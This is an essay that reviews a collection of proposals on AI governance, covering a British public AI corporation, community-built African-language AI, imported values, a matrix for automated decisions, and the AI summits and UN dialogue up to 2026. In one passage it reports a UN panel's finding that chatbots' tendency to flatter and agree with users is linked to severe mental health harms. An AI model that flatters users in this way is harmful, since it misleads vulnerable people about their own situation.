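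Tarkowski feared that licensing would favour the largest companies, but nearly the opposite has happened in the United States. The White House framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so the informal licensing falls on closed ones. Even without that exemption, governments would find open models harder to control. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at certain chokepoints, but that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Supreme Court rulings have also left the federal government little room to regulate such models, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

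### Jackson's British AI Corporation

Brandon Jackson wants the state to build AI itself. His British AI Corporation (BAIC) would be a national body that sells products, unlike the international laboratory that Jones considers. Jackson thinks that AI will raise productivity only if people trust it enough to use it, and that neither the government nor the technology companies have earned that trust. He cites the Post Office scandal, in which Fujitsu's faulty computer system led to grave injustices, and the health service's contract, worth up to £330 million, with a group led by the American company Palantir.

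His model is the early BBC. Britain wanted the economic benefits of radio in 1922 but disliked how commercial it had become in America. The BBC took a share of the price of every radio set, so it had to make programmes that gave people a reason to buy one.

The BAIC would have a charter committing it to fairness, honesty and creativity, and the public could hold it to those commitments. After an initial public grant, it would get most of its income from people and organisations using its products. It would pay museums and other cultural institutions for data instead of taking it from the internet, make it easier for businesses to switch between AI models, and compete for government contracts.

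The BBC's history supports Jackson's case less than he suggests. The BBC of 1922 was a private company owned by radio manufacturers, and became a public corporation only in 1927. It also had a monopoly on broadcasting, whereas the BAIC would have to win customers from ChatGPT and its rivals, and its income would depend on how much those customers used its products. Jackson wants it to raise the price of features that make society less fair, or switch them off, but doing either would risk losing revenue. A charter could help managers resist that financial pressure, though it wouldn't remove it.

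Jackson suggests about £250 million to start with, which he says would let the BAIC hire hundreds of experts and bring "world-class AI systems to market". A footnote shows the sum:

500 people × £100,000 a year × 5 years = £250 million

Salaries alone use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for computing or for the data that the BAIC is supposed to buy. Employers' national insurance, at the rates in force when Jackson wrote, would add about £31 million, before pensions or offices. For computing, Jackson proposes preferential access to public supercomputers, but that moves the cost to another budget. The Bristol machine he cites cost £225 million, nearly as much as the entire BAIC. A salary of £100,000 is also not much for researchers whom leading AI companies want to hire.

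The budget looks more realistic if the BAIC doesn't train its own frontier model. In 2026 it could have adapted an open-weight model a few months behind the best and spent its money on services, testing and data. It would then depend on Moonshot or Amazon to keep publishing their weights, but they could not take back any weights it had already downloaded.

Britain has since put public money mainly into computing and private companies. The Labour government elected in July 2024 first shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects its predecessor had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In January 2025 it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to expand public computing for AI research twentyfold by 2030, and that June it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. The Bristol supercomputer opened in July. The government also promised up to £500 million for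 a Sovereign AI Unit, which was set up to work with and invest in British companies rather than build AI itself.

Humphrey, a set of tools that a government team built for civil servants, comes closer to Jackson's idea of shared public software. But in 2025 the state owned only the tools, which ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Siminyu's case for community-built AI

Kathleen Siminyu worries that models built in the West will work badly for other societies and then squeeze out local alternatives. She calls this danger "colonial AI", and Gwagwa discusses it in more detail. Much of the problem is that the web contains little good text in many African languages, so a model may produce gibberish that resembles the language and have little information about the places where people speak it.

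Her most striking evidence is a test by Lelapa AI, a South African company, in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored zero for translation involving Zulu. The test used BLEU, a standard score that compares a machine translation with one by a human:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine translation that also appear in the human one, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. BP lowers the score of translations that are too short. The formula multiplies the four shares, so a text with no matching four-word sequence scores zero, even if many of its words are correct. Zulu often expresses in one word what English says in several, so long matches are rarer in Zulu text. The zero therefore shows that ChatGPT translated very badly, but it may still have known some Zulu. Lelapa also builds its own African-language models, and its test was 16 months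 old when the collection appeared.

Siminyu's example of what communities can achieve is a 2021 challenge run by Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning network. More than 350 volunteers looked for drugs against leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease of poverty that companies had neglected. The existing treatment was long, painful and sometimes toxic. The volunteers identified several promising drugs, which the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative then evaluated, but Siminyu does not report a new treatment.

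Siminyu also wants communities to keep control of their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori charity in New Zealand, collected recordings and other data in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policies had nearly wiped out. It wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, which makes access to the data depend on Māori customs and values, to stop foreign companies from using the data to build products and sell them back to the Māori. Tarkowski also praises Te Hiku, as a user of open-source technology. But the licence protects the community by making its data less open, since a dataset that anyone may use is available to the companies Te Hiku wanted to keep out. Neither he nor Siminyu discusses this tension between their essays.

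Siminyu predicts that community-built AI will probably outperform global systems on local questions. Later results only partly support this. *IrokoBench* (Adelani and colleagues, 2025) tested models on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in 17 African languages. All the models did much worse in these languages than in English or French, as Siminyu would expect, but the best was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a global commercial system. The strongest open model reached less than two-thirds of GPT-4o's performance, a much wider gap than headline comparisons of open and closed models suggest.

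Local data still made a difference. For *Lugha-Llama* (2025), Buzaaba and colleagues took one of Meta's open-weight Llama models and trained it further on carefully chosen African-language text, mixed with educational material in English. The resulting model scored higher than others of similar size on the same tests. The researchers avoided the cost of building a model from scratch only because Meta had published the weights.

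## Whose values and voices should shape the rules?

Kathleen Siminyu's worry about "colonial AI" was largely practical, since models built in the West work badly in many African languages. In the same collection by Krasodomski and colleagues, the human rights lawyer Arthur Gwagwa makes a political argument. It implies that even a foreign system that worked well could do harm, because it would carry its makers' values.

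### Gwagwa on imported values

Gwagwa writes that for African countries, the fact that American and Chinese AI are both foreign matters more than which one wins. In his "very simple terms", American systems stress individual autonomy and turn social relationships into commodities, while Chinese systems advance social control. Social media set the precedent when algorithms from Silicon Valley changed norms on privacy and free expression around the world. He expects AI to have even more influence as people hand more of their decisions to it.

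Storing data in the country does not solve the problem. Senegal moved government data onto domestic servers but relied on Chinese builders for the national data centre it opened in 2021. Gwagwa suspects that such policies are partly for show. He also objects to China's collection of biometric data from Africans, which its laboratories need to train their algorithms on black faces.

Gwagwa also criticises the EU, which exports little AI but does export rules. He thinks African states may, without being forced, follow the EU's AI Act to reach European customers, as some have already done with European standards on cyber governance. He calls this "a form of domination based on paternalism", because it could stop Africans from governing by their own values of community and fair distribution.

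This is the weakest part of his argument. He names no provision of the AI Act that conflicts with communal values, and a country could meet European rules for its exports while setting different ones at home. The pressure has also been slow to arrive, as the EU has since postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

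Gwagwa proposes an "overlapping consensus" that would take its values mainly from the Global South and Europe. Some of these values would come from ubuntu, an African ethic that promotes harmony, collective action and the common good. He wants communities that have experienced colonialism and oppression to lead a global public debate on universal AI rules, within an international human rights framework. Europe would then have allies against American and Chinese dominance.

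The phrase "overlapping consensus" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people with different beliefs about how to live can support the same basic rules, each for their own reasons. That works as long as their reasons lead to the same rule. Suppose a clinic wants to train a diagnostic model on a village's health records, and one family refuses. European privacy law starts from the rights of each person. An ethic of community might give more weight to the common benefit, although its followers could argue that a community should not override its members. Gwagwa doesn't explain how to settle such a case. He admits that communal values have "their own downsides" but doesn't name any, and his only example of a debate that has ignored ubuntu is the one over whether humans owe anything to robots.

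It is also unclear who would speak for Africa. The continent has more than 50 states, and the word ubuntu comes from the languages of southern Africa. Gwagwa offers no evidence that people in Senegal or Egypt would choose it as their starting point. His own account of Senegal shows why he might not trust governments, the obvious representatives, to speak for their people. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, similarly objects to treating the "Global South" as a single political actor. It points out that India, Rwanda and Nigeria compete to offer AI companies their populations as a route to growth. Gwagwa wants the people most affected by AI to help shape the rules, but has no method for choosing them.

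### Mantegna's test for automated decisions

Micaela Mantegna, the lead drafter of the ethics chapter in Argentina's 2019 AI plan, asks which decisions people should leave to AI at all. She worries that models repeat the inequalities of the past because they learn from it. Early recruitment models for male-dominated jobs, for example, discriminated against women. Generative AI can make this worse, because the biased text and images it produces may later become training data.

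Her "ethical AI matrix" scores a decision as low, medium or high on three factors. The result is green (automate it), yellow (provide human oversight or a way to appeal) or red (never use AI). She works through two examples:

| Factor | Film recommendation | Court verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the decision | Low: the viewer's history may be enough | High: the court must weigh facts, context, values and law |
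| Impact | Low: at worst, a few wasted minutes | High: it can change a person's life |
| Need for explanation | Low: nobody needs detailed reasons | High: the court must explain its reasoning |
| Result | Green | Red |

Both examples are easy because all three scores agree. Three factors with three levels each give 27 combinations, and in 24 of them the scores are mixed. Mantegna gives no rule for those. A car's emergency braking system, for example, makes a simple decision with a very large impact. Going by the highest score would mean banning a device that saves lives. Averaging the scores might give yellow, but no driver can review a decision the car makes in a fraction of a second. Police use of facial recognition is also mixed, since people recognise faces easily but a mistake can lead to a false arrest. Mantegna says an 80 per cent match is not reliable enough for police use, but doesn't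 assign that use a colour.

One bad film recommendation does no harm, but a service that makes millions of them influences which films people watch. Mantegna's second step could catch this, since it lists eight aspects of a system's effect on society, including its scale, its bias, and whether people can opt out. But she doesn't score them or say whether a bad result would turn a green decision yellow.

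The complexity factor rests on her premise that AI is "not good at understanding values and contextual references". She supports it with a 2018 blog post and a 2016 rule of thumb from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, that a task suits automation if a person could do it with less than a second of thought. Both sources were already old in 2024, and Ng's rule no longer comes close to describing what AI can do. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months. If that rate had held for the 25 months between the collection and the panel's report, the capacity would have grown between 12-fold (2^(25/7)) and 76-fold (2^(25/4)).

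But writing software is a different task from judging values. The panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, which suggests models can still badly misread a person's situation. Siminyu's evidence on African languages is another reason for caution. Whether AI handles context well now depends on the task, the language and the people involved, so anyone using the matrix should test the system instead of assuming it will fail.

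This also makes the court verdict a harder case. If a model could weigh context as well as a judge, complexity would no longer be a reason to keep it out of court. The other two scores would still be high, and Mantegna has no rule for that combination. A better reason for keeping human judges is that defendants deserve a decision from someone answerable for it, but she leaves accountability to the second step.

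### Lane and King on sharing the work

Mira Lane and Stacey King, the two Google employees, are more concerned with who takes part in making the rules than with which values the rules reflect. They think competition is making cooperation harder, as companies rush products to market and governments seek AI's economic and military benefits for themselves. They warn that this could lead to protectionist rules and distrust between businesses and governments.

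Lane and King would start with what already exists, such as laws on privacy, discrimination, competition and intellectual property, and the expertise of standards bodies and treaty organisations. Regulators and technical experts would then work together to find "genuine gaps". Lane and King also want academics, charities and open-source developers to have computing power, public datasets and training so they can help develop AI. Governments could pool public data and provide safe environments for testing models. Companies would agree on common benchmarks for safety and fairness, and neutral forums would develop watermarks for AI-generated content.

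Much of this is sensible. A court can apply discrimination law to a biased recruitment model without waiting for an AI treaty. Lane and King also reject leaving critical decisions "solely" to the people who develop the technology, which is a real concession from employees of a leading developer. But they don't say who would pay for the computing power, or who decides when the parties can't agree. A company and a regulator may well disagree about whether a gap is "genuine", and starting from existing law puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule.

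They have in effect already taken a side in a likely dispute over ownership, because they want companies to be able to publish details of their training data without endangering their intellectual property. Gwagwa also calls for a multi-stakeholder approach, but he wants it to challenge "fundamental assumptions about proprietary research" and to consider shared ownership, so they could all take part in the same process and still disagree about who owns what.

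### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

More people took part in the summits after Seoul. France hosted the next one in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-host and more than 1,000 participants. It was called the AI Action Summit, whereas Bletchley had been a safety summit. In his speech there, the US vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China and India, backed the final statement, but the United States and the UK did not.

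The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was far larger. Delegates from over 100 countries attended, including more than 20 heads of state and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Attendance estimates range from 300,000, in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), to the 600,000 recorded participants cited by Alanoca and Okolo (2026) in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* Most attendees came for the talks and exhibition and took no part in negotiations. Brookings called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

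This time the United States signed, along with China, the EU and every other G7 country. Brookings counted 91 countries and international organisations besides the United States. The declaration describes its frameworks as voluntary and non-binding, which helps to explain the American change of position, since Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. IAPS found no reference in the declaration to frontier AI, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) noted that the signatories had also ignored the UN's new panel and dialogue on AI.

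In New Delhi, AI companies made weaker promises about severe risks than they had in Seoul, and IAPS notes that several have yet to publish the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. They also offered to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages. Better language testing would do little about catastrophic risk, but it would directly address Siminyu's complaint.

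Pressure from companies only partly explains the move from safety to adoption. Brookings attributes the move to a fear in much of the world of being shut out of AI by cost, regulation, or systems that don't suit local needs. Governments at the summit often spoke of "sovereignty", which sounds like Gwagwa's cause, but they meant different things by it. India meant building its own AI, and France meant independence from concentrated technological power. The United States meant that countries should run American chips and models under local control, which Gwagwa would be unlikely to count as freedom from foreign values.

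Civil society groups had complained about access before the New Delhi summit. The AI Now Institute wrote that governments and companies had kept the second day of each summit for closed meetings with very few outsiders. India opened the summit to the public for the first time, and hundreds of thousands of people visited, but Alanoca and Okolo report that civil society organisations were still shut out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The organisers put the only all-women panel, where speakers raised some of these complaints, in a remote room in the last session of the last day.

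### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly has tried a more formal kind of participation. In August 2025 it agreed by consensus to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states and other groups can discuss it. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the two bodies "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

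The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, because good regulation depends on evidence but waiting for conclusive evidence could mean acting too late. The report supports Gwagwa's concern about dominance with figures showing that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

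The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6–7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 people and 163 national delegations. The preparatory consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, and most other groups put safety first. The effect of wider participation on the agenda can therefore depend on who is added, as inviting more governments tends to favour access and adoption, while more civil society groups and researchers tend to shift the focus to safety.

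The Dialogue was also a rough test of Gwagwa's consensus between Europe and the Global South. EJIL: Talk! compared the official statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, so the division was not simply between North and South. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 at the vote in February, which shows that a bloc's common position can hide large differences among its members. The bloc also negotiates alongside China, one of the two powers whose influence Gwagwa wants to reduce.

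There was more agreement on access to AI and on the capacity to govern it. The Dialogue's co-chairs listed this among four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They also listed human rights, which is hard to reconcile with the statements unless convergence means only that few governments objected. An overlapping consensus seems possible on sharing the technology, but there is little sign of one so far on the limits that governments and companies should accept when they use it.

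Five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as a start, but complained that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they ask for help with visas, especially for people from the Global South, and for closer links to the summit series.

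The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3–4 May 2027, the last meeting its mandate covers. The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, in time for a UN review that September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the first co-chairs found that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance.

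### Are the summits too big?

The next summit in the Bletchley series will also be in Geneva, on 21–22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, in charge of delivering its goals, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the planned budget is about six million francs and that the government says sponsors must have no influence. Switzerland also wants to focus on developing countries' participation. Alanoca and Okolo point out that Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, so many of the people Switzerland hopes to include will need help with costs and visas. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

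Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), an expert comment published during the New Delhi summit, predicted that the summit would produce no meaningful agreement on governance because it was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". The comment proposes "splintering to scale", in which smaller expert or regional meetings would work out and test solutions for larger gatherings to adopt later. Its examples of this approach include scientific reports, technical standards and attempts to agree on "red lines", such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. States with a reputation for building consensus, such as Singapore, Brazil and Switzerland, could champion the results.

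The prediction was right, and others had a similar impression. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that attended, complained that the summit covered so many subjects that it was difficult to build a coalition around any of them. But crowding can't be the whole explanation. Only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and they didn't agree on binding rules either. Chatham House concedes that many efforts will fail without Washington and Beijing, and a smaller meeting does not make either government more willing to accept limits.

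Large meetings also have advantages that the comment says little about, though it accepts that an imperfect summit is better than none. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that the Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table" for the first time. Small expert meetings tend to begin with people who already have expertise and can afford to travel. Chatham House warns organisers not to reproduce existing imbalances of power, but doesn't explain how to avoid it. Gwagwa could fairly call it paternalism too if a few countries write the solutions and everyone else joins later.

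Big summits can also make small meetings easier to hold. Researchers and campaigners already organise their own events on safety and ethics around the main programme, when ministers and executives are in town. DFRLab, despite criticising the declaration, credits New Delhi with giving African, Asian and Latin American countries a central place in the discussion for the first time.

The two approaches are compatible, and the UN already combines them to some extent. A panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence, and then governments and everyone else discuss it. The UN lacks a small group to turn that evidence into proposals. The panel has declined to recommend policies, so governments will have to draft the "common understandings" themselves.
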